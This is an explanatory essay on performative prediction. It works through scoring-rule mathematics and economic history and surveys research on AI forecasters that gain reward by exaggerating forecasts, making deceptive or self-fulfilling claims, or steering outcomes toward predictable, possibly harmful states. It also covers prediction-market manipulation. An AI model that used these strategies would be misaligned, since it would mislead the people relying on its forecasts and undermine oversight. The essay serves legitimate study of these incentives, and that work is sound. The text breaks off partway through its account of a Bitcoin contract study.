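# When an agent's actions and public statements both move the quantity it predicts

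## How an agent can move what it predicts

A forecast about people can change what those people do, and so change whether it comes true. Economists and sociologists have studied this problem since the 1920s, mostly in official forecasts, opinion polls and rumours. Machine learning researchers call it *performative prediction*, meaning prediction in which publishing or using a forecast changes the thing forecast. Much of the older work assumes a forecaster who wants only to be right. An agent whose reward depends on the result has different incentives, particularly if it can also post messages and act. It may get more reward by misleading its audience than by informing it, or by making claims that come true only because it made them.

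Suppose an investment firm runs a program that follows one share, now trading at $100. On Monday the program publishes the probability that the share will close above $100 on Friday. During the week it posts commentary on the company and trades the share with the firm's money. The firm rewards it for the accuracy of its forecast and for its trading profit. Friday's closing price is the *target quantity*, the number or event that an agent predicts and on which its reward depends. For other agents the target might be a click or an election result.

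Consumer agents sold in 2026 can already browse the web, send messages and buy things on a user's behalf.

### The routes from the agent to the price

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) contains a diagram of the simplest version of the problem. In a causal influence diagram, squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for its reward, and arrows between events for causes. For ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, arrows run from both the program's answer and the state of the world to the reward. No arrow joins the answer to the state of the world, because the right label for a photograph does not depend on what the program guesses.

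Their diagram of "self-fulfilling prophecies" adds the missing arrow. In their example, a system predicts share prices and is rewarded for matching the prices that form after people have traded on its predictions. It predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If enough people trust the system, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system receives full reward for accuracy.

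The program in the running example needs a larger diagram, with a square for each of the things it does:

| What the program does | How this reaches Friday's price | How this reaches the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a forecast | Readers change their beliefs, then their orders | Directly, because the firm compares forecast and price; also through the price |
| Posts commentary | Readers change their beliefs, then their orders | Only through the price |
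| Trades | Its own orders push the price up or down | Directly, because trades fix how many shares it holds; also through the price |

Trading is an *action channel*, which changes the target quantity through what the agent does. The forecast and the commentary are *speech channels*, which change it through what others come to believe. The two kinds can overlap, since a large purchase that other traders can see may persuade them that the buyer knows something, but the distinction is clear enough to compare cases. The firm checks the forecast against the price but doesn't check the commentary against anything, so one commentary post can be more rewarding than another only because of its effect on the price.

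The arrow from price to reward can also take two forms. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to push the environment towards a particular outcome. A program rewarded only for accurate forecasts gains from a price it can predict, whichever way the price moves. A program that holds 1,000 shares gains $1,000 for every dollar the price rises, whatever it forecast. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about elections, where each candidate would like to push the forecast that draws the most helpful reaction from voters.

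### Scoring a forecast that moves the outcome

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for forecasts under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting its true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The best-known is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. Scaled to run from −1 to 1, it is

S(p, y) = 1 − 2(y − p)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% earns 0.52 on average and a forecast of 80% earns 0.44.

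If q is the true chance of the event and p is the forecast, the average score is 1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)². The last term penalizes inaccuracy, and an honest forecaster brings it to zero. The middle term penalizes the unpredictability of the event itself. It is largest when q is one half, and a forecaster can reduce it only by influencing the event. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note that McCarthy explicitly stated the assumption of no influence as early as 1956. They prove that without this assumption, in general, no scoring rule except a constant payment remains proper.

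The *response function* f gives the true probability of the event once the forecast p is published. Suppose that a forecast of 50% gives the share a 60% chance of closing above $100, and that each increase of three percentage points in the forecast attracts enough buyers to raise that chance by one point. Then f(p) = 0.6 + (p − 0.5)/3. The slope, here one third, measures how strongly the forecast moves the outcome. A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still accurate after everyone has reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. In this example, the fixed point is 65%.

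But a forecast of 80% earns more on average than one of 65% (0.56 rather than 0.545), even though the chance it produces is only 70%. Overstating the chance by ten points lowers the program's average by 0.02, but making the share more predictable raises it by 0.035.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and its two central definitions, and the numbers above are a version of its biased-coin example. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it scores best when its own effect on the outcome is counted, which here means 80%. It is *performatively stable* if it scores best against the outcomes it produces, treated as fixed. Here that is 65%, because the best forecast of a 65% chance is 65%. In general, if the coin leans by μ before the forecast has any effect and the slope is ε, the stable forecast lies μ/(1 − ε) above one half and the optimal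 one μ/(1 − 2ε), so the two coincide only when the slope is zero. With μ at 0.1 and ε at one third, they lie 15 and 30 points above one half.

Which of these forecasts a learning program ends up with depends on how it learns. Suppose the firm refits the program every few months to what happened after its past forecasts, as if the forecasts had not affected those results. At a forecast of 60%, the share closes above $100 in 63.3% of weeks. The refitted program publishes 63.3%, the frequency moves to 64.4%, and after a few more rounds both settle at 65%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this when the response is mild enough and the scoring rule suitably curved, and that stable and optimal forecasts are then close together. A program that instead tries different forecasts and keeps whichever earned the most will move toward 80%. A change in a system's future data caused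 by its own outputs is also called *auto-induced distributional shift*.

### Whether a public forecast can be right at all

The first worry was about accuracy, not honesty. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

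The sociologist Robert Merton took up the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He tells a parable set in 1932 about a flourishing bank with plenty of liquid assets. Depositors hear a rumour that the bank is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money, and within two days it is insolvent. He contrasts this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect the comet's orbit. He applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers as strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with little choice but to break strikes. He called a self-defeating prediction a "suicidal prophecy" and left its study to others.

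Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern's worry mathematically. Herbert Simon's was about election polls, and *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) was about the market for a commodity. Both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but a single probability can be handled without it. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high, and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low. So if the true probability changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, at least one forecast in that range must be exactly right.

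An accurate forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, narrowed Grunberg and Modigliani's result by showing that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

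Palacio-Vera also divides the public into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road where they expect a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Hermits give f a downward slope, so only one forecast can be accurate. Trackers can make the slope steep enough for several forecasts to be accurate. He finds that if everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, an accurate public forecast is possible even when an accurate private one is not, because the announcement determines what people do. A forecaster with shares to sell could benefit from making such an announcement.

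The no-jumps condition can fail as well. Boeken and colleagues give the case of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a wave of infections exceeds 50%. If a wave comes exactly when there is no distancing, every possible forecast is wrong. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get round this problem by randomising, and can learn to do so efficiently from data. In the pandemic case, it could toss a coin to choose between forecasting 49% and 51%. Its forecasts would always be about 50%, and a wave would follow about half the time. The record would look well calibrated, but a forecaster that had just drawn 49% would know that a wave was certain.

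The same paper proves that accuracy in this sense guarantees very little. If the public is so trusting that f(p) = p, every forecast is accurate. Yet a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 on average, the worst score available, while forecasts of 0% and 100% each score a perfect 1. If the firm rewards only the score, the program does best by announcing either a certain rise or a certain fall, and the score gives it no reason to prefer whichever is better for other people. How far this can happen in practice depends on the slope, which is hard to measure. Rochberg (1967), in the RAND Corporation paper *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, cited a review of research on election polls and early broadcasts of results. The review found no evidence of large net effects on the outcome and some evidence of several small ones. Rochberg found no good evidence either way for the stock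 market.

Rochberg also pointed out, as the 1954 papers had not, that the source of a prediction might have little faith in it and care mainly about its effects. He wondered whether a national leader could carry out a policy by making the right prediction at the right time. Machine learning research has since returned to the question of how predictions affect outcomes, through models whose forecasts feed directly into decisions. Perdomo and colleagues open with a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field now aims to find algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about.

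### False claims, self-fulfilling claims and announced plans

On Tuesday the program falsely posts that the company has lost its largest customer. The statement stays false however far the share price then falls. It is a *deceptive claim* if it differs from what the speaker expects or knows and the speaker makes it to gain from others believing it. A learning program may have no clear beliefs, in which case the term covers a misleading statement that training selected because it brought reward. The 80% forecast is also a deceptive claim if the program that publishes it expects 70%.

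Suppose instead that the program posts only that the share will close below $100, readers sell in response, and the share closes below $100. This is a *self-fulfilling claim*, a statement that becomes true because people respond to it. Merton required the belief to be false at the outset. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, requires it only to be "false or arbitrary", since there is sometimes no fact of the matter beforehand. His test is whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the cause, thinking the belief reflects how things already stood. A self-fulfilling claim can be accurate and still be manipulative. If forecasts of 10% and 90% would both prove accurate, a program that holds the share has a strong incentive to publish 90%.

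An agent may also base a forecast on its own plans. The program intends to sell a large block of shares on Thursday, knows that the sale will push the price below $100, and on Monday puts the chance of a higher close at 5%. The forecast is accurate and misleads no one about the price. Biggs's question separates this case from the previous one, because the share would still fall if the program made the sale but changed the forecast. The problem is therefore in the action channel. If the program sells to make its forecast come true, that is *outcome manipulation*, which means influencing an event to profit from a forecast or bet about it. Actual schemes often combine the channels. In a *pump and dump*, the holder of an asset promotes it, with claims that may be false or merely enthusiastic, and then sells at the raised price.

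We can't tell these cases apart from a good track record. Merton observed that the prophet will point to the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. In Perdomo's statistical version of the point, someone who sees only forecasts and outcomes may be unable to distinguish a forecaster that shapes the outcomes from one that merely predicts them well. Biggs thinks the strongest evidence comes from experiments that change only the belief, such as telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils have exceptional promise and testing the pupils at the end of the year. The firm could run a similar experiment by withholding the program's forecasts and posts in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the Friday closes with those in other weeks.

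## A forecaster whose only influence is its forecast

Suppose the firm closes the program's trading account and stops its commentary. The program now does nothing except publish a probability, and the firm rewards it only for accuracy. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) works out how far such a forecaster will depart from the truth. The work was motivated by "oracle AI", a proposed design for powerful systems that would make forecasts but pursue no goals of their own.

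Their forecaster knows the response function f, but whoever pays it does not. It picks the forecast p with the highest expected score, given that publishing p makes the true probability f(p). They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is published, so the honest forecasts are exactly the fixed points of f. Boeken and colleagues proved that only a constant payment stays proper, but the proof does not show how far forecasts depart from honesty under other rules, or whether a well-chosen rule can keep those departures small.

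### Trading accuracy for predictability

Take a response function with a single fixed point p* and a constant slope α:

f(p) = p* + α(p − p*)

Let p* be 0.7. If the program publishes 70%, the share has a 70% chance of closing above $100, and the program's average score under the quadratic rule is 0.58.

For a forecast p and a true chance q, the earlier formula for the average score simplifies to 1 − 2p² + 2q(2p − 1). Put f(p) in place of q and differentiate, and the effect of raising the forecast slightly is

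4(f(p) − p) + 2α(2p − 1)

The first term is the cost of inaccuracy. At the fixed point it is zero, so the first small step away from honesty costs almost nothing. The second term is the gain from making the outcome easier to predict. At 70% it equals 0.8α, which is positive for any positive slope, so the program always does better by going a little above 70%. It stops where the two terms cancel:

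p − f(p) = α(p − ½)

The left-hand side equals (1 − α)(p − p*), and solving for p gives

p = ½ + (1 − α)(p* − ½)/(1 − 2α)

With α = 0.2, this forecast is 0.5 + 0.16/0.6, or about 0.767. The true chance is then 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.067, or about 0.713. Overstating the chance by five points lowers the program's average score by 0.006, but the more predictable outcome raises it by 0.011, so the score rises from 0.580 to 0.585.

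With α = 0.4 the formula gives 1.1, which is not a probability. The score is still rising when the forecast reaches 1, so the program announces that the share is certain to close above $100. The true chance is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. This forecast scores 1 if it comes true and −1 if it fails, so the program averages 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

The size of the distortion depends on the rule. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and developers of language models use the same quantity, with the sign reversed, as the error to minimise in training. A forecast of certainty that fails costs infinitely much under this rule, so the program never announces certainty unless the event really is certain. The same calculation for both rules, with p* = 0.7, gives:

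| Slope α | Best report, quadratic rule | True chance | Best report, logarithmic rule | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | 85% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94% | 98% | 93% |

At a slope of 0.8, the program overstates the chance by only about six points under either rule, less than at 0.4. But its forecast has raised the chance from 70% to more than 90%. Someone auditing the program by comparing forecasts with outcomes would therefore find a smaller error at 0.8 than at 0.4, even though the program has more influence on the outcome at 0.8.

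Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same problem can arise under any strictly proper rule. For any such rule and any fixed point p* other than 0% or 100%, some inaccurate forecast scores higher than p* under some response function with a slope below one and no other fixed point. Their proof starts with a public so trusting that every forecast is accurate. Some other forecast must then score higher than p*, because a strictly proper rule gives accurate forecasts a higher score at one or both extremes than at p*. The proof then makes the public very slightly less trusting, so that only p* is exactly accurate. The scores change so little that the other forecast still scores higher.

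They also show that if the response function is smooth and drawn at random from a suitably broad range, then with probability one the best forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is not a fixed point. The honest forecast is best only by coincidence, for example if the response function's slope is zero at the fixed point. Under the quadratic rule, it can also be best if the fixed point is exactly 50%, because neither outcome is then more likely and the forecaster has no side to lean towards.

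### How much a better rule can help

Let G(p) be the average score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is p. For the quadratic rule, G falls from 1 at the extremes to 0.5 in the middle. How steep G is at a given forecast measures what the forecaster gains from a more certain outcome. How sharply G curves there measures what it loses by being inaccurate. For any smooth proper rule, the best forecast between the extremes satisfies

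p − f(p) = (slope of f) × (slope of G)/(curvature of G)

Oesterheld and colleagues use this to derive a limit on misreporting. If the slope of f never exceeds L, the error is at most L times the largest value of that last ratio. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the limit is L/2, so a slope of 0.2 can produce an error of at most 10 percentage points, compared with about five in the worked example. In their simulations with slopes up to one half, the best forecast's error reached the limit for some position of the fixed point. For the logarithmic rule, the limit is a little over 0.22L.

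A rule therefore produces honest forecasts if its G curves sharply everywhere relative to its slope. With two outcomes, an exponential G does this. If G is proportional to e^(Kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K at every forecast, so a large enough K brings the error arbitrarily close to zero.

K has to be 20 to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point when the slope is 0.2. The rule then penalizes a small mistake of a given size e^10 times as much near 75% as near 25%, or about 22,000 times. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. A model trained on such a rule might hardly learn to forecast in the range where the penalties are small. The researchers also prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has such an imbalance, even among forecasts between 25% and 75%,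 and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, even extreme stakes can't rule out error. A forecast about two outcomes can only move up or down a line, and the rule can penalise movement in both directions. Forecasts about three outcomes fill a triangle, which contains curves along which G is constant. The forecaster can move along such a curve with little penalty, and some response functions reward this by making the outcome more predictable. For any limit on the slope, some error therefore remains possible under every proper rule, and it shrinks no faster than in proportion to the slope.

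That theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but it does not show that a good rule must allow large errors. For small slopes, the proof establishes an unavoidable error of only about 1.3% of the slope.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested an ordinary rule, the quadratic rule, by simulating forecasts about five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions, found the best-scoring forecast for each, and dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, which is about the error from overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. The middle half of the runs fell between 0.042 and 0.138.

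This average comes from imaginary audiences that were very responsive. The paper's fitted line implies an average slope of about 0.56, and few real forecasts are likely to have so much influence. Inaccuracy was also more strongly correlated with the distance between the fixed point and an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41) than with the slope (0.31). The forecaster tended to exaggerate more when one outcome was already the favourite, as the formula for two outcomes would suggest.

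### Choosing between accurate forecasts

So far there has been one accurate forecast, and the question was whether the program would publish it. When there are several, even a perfectly honest forecaster has to choose between them. In an example that Oesterheld and colleagues give, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

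f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of those forecasts would be accurate. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of 60% scores 0.52 on average, while 10% and 90% both score 0.82. The forecaster therefore has a strong reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank will probably survive.

Other proper rules can break the tie, but they don't take depositors' interests into account either. Under the exponential rule, an honest forecaster's score always increases with the probability of whichever outcome the designer labelled as the event. The rule therefore favours a 90% chance of a run if the event is "there is a run", and a 10% chance if the event is "there is no run". No strictly proper rule ranks the middle forecast first. A designer who knew the fixed points could choose the label to benefit depositors,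 but would then be using the rule to steer the outcome.

If the forecaster is free to be inaccurate, the quadratic rule is also no longer neutral between a run and no run. In this example, the forecaster scores best by reporting that a run is certain, which makes the true chance 94.6% and gives an average score of 0.89. Its best optimistic report is a 3% chance of a run, which makes the true chance 8% and gives an average score of 0.84. The forecaster predicts the run because this public is easier to push all the way to panic than all the way to calm.

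### Whether forecasts move people

If no one reacts to the forecast, the slope is zero and the problem disappears. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants to test whether people choose differently when they believe an AI has predicted their choice.

The task was a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant chooses after the contents are fixed and without seeing the prediction. Whatever box B contains, taking both boxes yields $1 more than taking only B. But a participant who thinks the AI foresaw their choice may treat taking only B as evidence that it contains the $3.

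In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only box B when told that an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when told that a random wheel had decided. In the second study, with 601 people, 45% took only box B when told of an AI, 42% when the AI had first chatted with them, and 15% when told of a random generator. Across the two studies, the AI framing multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

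The researchers had not told participants how accurate the AI was. Participants in the second study estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. Even for someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the prediction, taking only box B has the higher expected payoff only if the accuracy is above two thirds, so average beliefs about accuracy don't explain the result. Those who took one box and those who took two also gave similar estimates. A third study used hypothetical decisions about job interviews, data plans and freelance work. In that study, 37% of participants made the equivalent of taking only box B when human experts made the prediction, compared with 27% when an AI did and 11% when there was no prediction.

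In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned a supposed AI's prediction and their winnings after each. No algorithm made the predictions; 100 people were always told the AI had predicted they would take only box B, and the other 101 were always told it had predicted they would take both. The share of choices matching the prediction rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, which Naito and Shirado describe as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

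Accuracy rose among the people for whom the AI always predicted taking both boxes and stayed roughly level in the other group. A simpler explanation for the rise is that people may have learned from their winnings to take both boxes, without being influenced by the prediction itself. Box B was always empty for the first group, so taking it alone earned nothing and taking both earned a dollar. A comparison group with the same payoffs and no AI would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study had none. Even so, 30.6% of the first group took only box B in the last round, after four rounds in which doing so paid nothing.

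The experiments therefore give good evidence that people act differently when they think something has predicted them. They don't measure the slope of a response function, because no participant saw a forecast before choosing and nobody varied a published probability.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, continuously publish a probability as a price. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a change in this price affects behaviour only if it lasts and many different traders take part, mostly trading in the same direction. The main audience is donors, party officials and journalists, who respond to market prices much more than ordinary voters do.

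Two events in the 2024 US presidential campaign illustrate the first condition. On the trading platform Polymarket, the implied chance of a Trump victory jumped by 11 percentage points after the June debate with Biden, but only two points remained four hours later. It jumped by the same amount after the assassination attempt in July and stayed there. Nechepurenko combines the three conditions into an index and predicts that the second price change, which scores about 0.68, had more influence than the first, which scores about 0.15.

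Nobody has tested that prediction. The data did not include how concentrated the trading was, so Nechepurenko calculated the index by assuming it was moderate in every case. The index also counts one-sided trading as a sign of consensus, although Nechepurenko acknowledges that manipulation of a thin market would look the same. The article does not establish that prices affected donors or anyone else, because those people were also watching the polls and the debate.

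A price can also be self-defeating. If a market gives a candidate an 85% chance, supporters may stay at home and opponents may work harder. Remain lost the Brexit referendum after betting markets gave it about a 75% chance on the day, and Hillary Clinton lost in 2016 after prominent forecasts in October gave her between 84% and 90%. These losses are suggestive at best, since events with a 25% chance happen often, and Nechepurenko concedes that the direction of the effect can't be known in advance.

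The direction of a forecast's influence affects how a forecaster would misreport. If the slope in the worked example with p* = 0.7 is instead −0.2, a higher forecast makes the outcome less likely. The best report under the quadratic rule is then 67%, and the true chance is nearly 71%. The forecaster understates the favourite's chances to keep the favourite's supporters from relaxing. Readers who knew only that the forecaster had an incentive to mislead wouldn't know whether to adjust its forecasts up or down.

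Influence also doesn't seem to depend much on a good record. Nechepurenko cites Clinton and Huang, who analyzed more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 elections and found that Polymarket, the most visible platform, favored the correct outcome in 67% of its markets, while the much smaller PredictIt did so in 93%.

### Predictors that favour predictable worlds

A forecaster can do little harm by giving a single probability about a share price. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a much more capable system, a language model that can make predictions about the world in general and that people consult about research, policy and the distant future. If the model tries to be accurate and accounts for its own influence, it has a reason to give answers that lead to stable, predictable situations. They point out that such situations are generally not good,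 since living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

This holds even for a predictor that optimizes only its score on the current question. A predictor that also optimized its later scores could use its current answer to make later questions easier, or to change which questions people ask.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that people's refusal to carry out plans forecast to end in disaster doesn't solve the problem, because it only gives the predictor an incentive to look for predictable futures that seem good to its readers, who are poor judges of complicated and distant outcomes. A forecast of a bad outcome can also come true even though everyone can see that the outcome is bad. If a trusted model predicts that the market will fall, each shareholder does better by selling, even if they want the market to rise.

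The scoring-rule results support part of this by showing that the incentive exists and which direction it takes. But a forecaster can only bring about what its audience's reactions allow. In the worked example with a slope of 0.2, no forecast can raise the chance above 76%, however much the program would gain from certainty. A predictor can cause a catastrophe by forecasting alone only if some forecast would lead people to bring it about. Whether such a forecast exists depends on how much people trust the predictor and what they use it for, and the mathematics of scoring doesn't cover either.

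The larger dispute is whether a trained predictor would pursue accuracy in this way at all. A commenter on the post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objected that such arguments are about an imagined agent shut in a box and told to make its predictions match reality, whereas real predictors are models fitted to past observations and then extrapolated. The reply was that the model that best fits the data may itself be a planner, because planning is a more general method than a collection of rules of thumb. This is a conjecture about what training finds, and the exchange includes no experiment to support it.

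Hubinger and colleagues accept much of the premise. They assume only that some models could plausibly try to maximise accuracy. They also note that a model trained on historical data has never influenced the events it was learning to predict. Training therefore rewarded it neither for taking its influence into account nor for ignoring it.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, focuses on this case. It calls a predictor "consequence-blind" if it chooses its answer without considering the answer's effects, and "consequence-aware" otherwise. Both kinds can fit a historical record equally well, and their answers differ only once people start to act on them. Rubi and Johannes think a fully consequence-blind predictor is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes one more likely. They are more hopeful that ordinary training produces predictors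 that treat each question separately, though they are unsure of that too.

The training method matters more once a system learns from the effects of its own forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods that treat outcomes as given lead a system to a fixed point or near one, as happens with the share program that the firm refits to past results. Stop-gradient training builds on the same idea. The fixed point the system reaches depends on where it started, not on which one scores best. In the bank-run example, the system could still settle on 90%, but not because causing a run improved its score.

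Learning by trial and error leads to exaggeration, though perhaps slowly. In the worked example with a slope of 0.2, reporting 77% instead of 70% raises the average score by only 0.005, while chance moves each individual score by far more. To detect the difference at two standard errors, a learner would need roughly 50,000 independent forecasts with each report, all with known outcomes. With a slope of 0.4, where the best report is certainty, about 800 of each would be enough. A weekly share forecast would take about 15 years to produce 800 results for just one of the two reports. A system that makes millions of predictions a day could collect them almost at once, and a forecaster that already understood its audience could work out the best report without trials.

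## Bettors who can change the outcome

A forecaster that can only publish a number has to influence its readers to change the outcome. An employee who forecasts whether the company will ship a product on time can also delay the product, and can earn more by causing a delay and then forecasting it honestly.

Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of an event with a 60% chance scores 0.52 on average. That average rises to 0.68 if the employee works late and raises the chance to 80%, and to 0.82 if the employee hides a bug and cuts the chance to 10%. An honest forecaster's average score is 1 − 2q(1 − q) at a true chance of q, which rises as q moves from 1/2 towards 0 or 1, so the rule rewards making either failure or success more certain.

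Sabotage earns more than working late if it brings the chance below 20%. It is also often easier, since one person can delay a product that takes twenty people to finish. The saboteur gives up no accuracy, unlike a forecaster that can only speak. Only the drawbacks of acting, such as the risk of getting caught, deter the employee.

### Paying forecasters not to cause harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for ways to pay forecasters without rewarding them for causing harm. Their examples of the problem are an in-house market on a product release, which may reward sabotage, and a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which may reward terrorism. They call a payment scheme "principal-aligned" if it gives forecasters no reason to act against the interests of whoever pays for the forecasts (the principal),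 and they work out which proper scoring rules have this property.

Suppose the company pays the quadratic score plus a bonus of 2 if the product ships on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty still earns the most. But an honest forecaster's average payment is now 1 + 2q², which always rises with the chance of success, q. It is 1.72 at 60%, 2.28 at 80% and 1.02 at 10%, so an employee who lowers the chance from 60% to 10% through sabotage loses 0.70. A bonus of 1 would be too small, because the average payment would fall as the chance rose from 0% to 25%, and an employee on a project that was already failing could still gain by making sure it failed.

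The bonus has to be as large as the whole range of the score, and the company has to offer it to every forecaster who could do damage. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned scheme must in the worst case pay roughly n times as much as a scheme without that protection. They find a similar overpayment when the principal's interests are uncertain or when forecasters can take only some actions.

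### Opponents and partners

Traders in a market hold positions, so each gains from a particular outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, gave what they believed was the first formal analysis of traders who can also influence that outcome. Their traders are employees who bet on whether a project will meet its deadline and can spend effort to help or hinder it. The employees start with different opinions, so optimists buy contracts that pay if the project succeeds and pessimists buy contracts that pay if it fails. Each group then works towards the outcome it bet on. Their efforts partly cancel out, so some effort is wasted.

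Opposing bettors' efforts usually don't cancel completely. In the model, effort shifts the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and a given shift changes the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%. A shift of 0.1 moves a 50% chance by 2.5 points but a 90% chance by only 0.9. So if two traders are equally cautious, the one whose belief is closer to 50% pushes harder. If the market gives the project a 20% chance, the optimist pushes harder and the project's chances improve, while at 80% the pessimist pushes harder and they get worse. Opposing bettors therefore pull the outcome towards even odds, whereas a single scored forecaster pushes it towards certainty. This result depends on some strong assumptions, including that traders ignore their own effect on the market price, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "perhaps unrealistic".

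Traders who can influence the outcome may also cooperate. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) model a game between two people, Alice and Bob. Suppose each has a private impression of a teacher, good or bad. They can bet on the average of two votes about the teacher, and then they cast those votes themselves. Each vote is 0 or 1, so the average is 0, ½ or 1. The market opens at 50%. Alice trades first, and Bob trades second if he turns up at the market. If he doesn't, he still votes, and he votes honestly.

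An automated market maker pays each trader for improving the price. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who moves the price from a to b earns (v − a)² − (v − b)², where v is the average vote. Suppose Alice raises the price from 50% to 75%. Bob can infer that she will vote 1, because voting 0 after that trade would lose her money. If Bob also votes 1, the average is 1, and he earns 0.25² = 0.0625 by moving the price to 100%. If he votes 0, the average is ½, and he earns the same amount by moving the price back to 50%. At any price above 75%, Bob would earn more by voting against Alice. She therefore stops at 75%, Bob votes with her, and she earns 0.5² − 0.25² = 0.1875, three quarters of their joint profit.

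Alice also misreports her forecast when she sets the price. Suppose she thinks Bob is 75% likely to have a good impression of the teacher and 50% likely to trade. She expects an average vote of about 0.94 but sets the price at 75% to leave Bob a reason to join her. She would set an honest price only if his chance of trading were below about 5%, with her belief about his impression unchanged. In that case, an observer could work out her impression from the price, provided her impression affects what she expects Bob's to be.

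When Bob does trade, the final price always matches the vote exactly. But his vote depends only on Alice's trade, so the market can forecast the ratings perfectly while revealing little about the teacher. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a fuller version of the work by Chakraborty and Das, compares the model to Augur, a betting platform where the people who report outcomes can also bet on them. It also shows that adding honest voters who don't trade can make Bob's trades informative again. The model doesn't apply to a large election, where one voter has almost no influence.

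### The five-minute Bitcoin contract

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Anyone who holds the contract can also trade Bitcoin and so move the price that decides the bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) investigated whether people did this.

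Until August 2026, each contract settled on a single reading of a price that the data service Chainlink compiles from many exchanges. Dai and colleagues measured trading on Binance, the largest of these exchanges, whose price is usually within a few hundredths of a percent of Chainlink's. In half of all windows, Bitcoin's price moves by less than 0.066% from start to finish, so even a small push in the last seconds can change which side wins. Although traders exchange $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance in a typical window, compared with about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket, a manipulator only has to outweigh the other Bitcoin orders in the last few seconds.

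Dai and colleagues used the launch as a natural experiment, comparing the eight weeks after it with July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered short Bitcoin contracts of this type. They measured net order flow, the difference between the dollar value of aggressive buying and selling. Compared with the rest of the window, net order flow in the last ten seconds was about 50% higher after the launch than before, and price moves in those seconds were about 15% larger.

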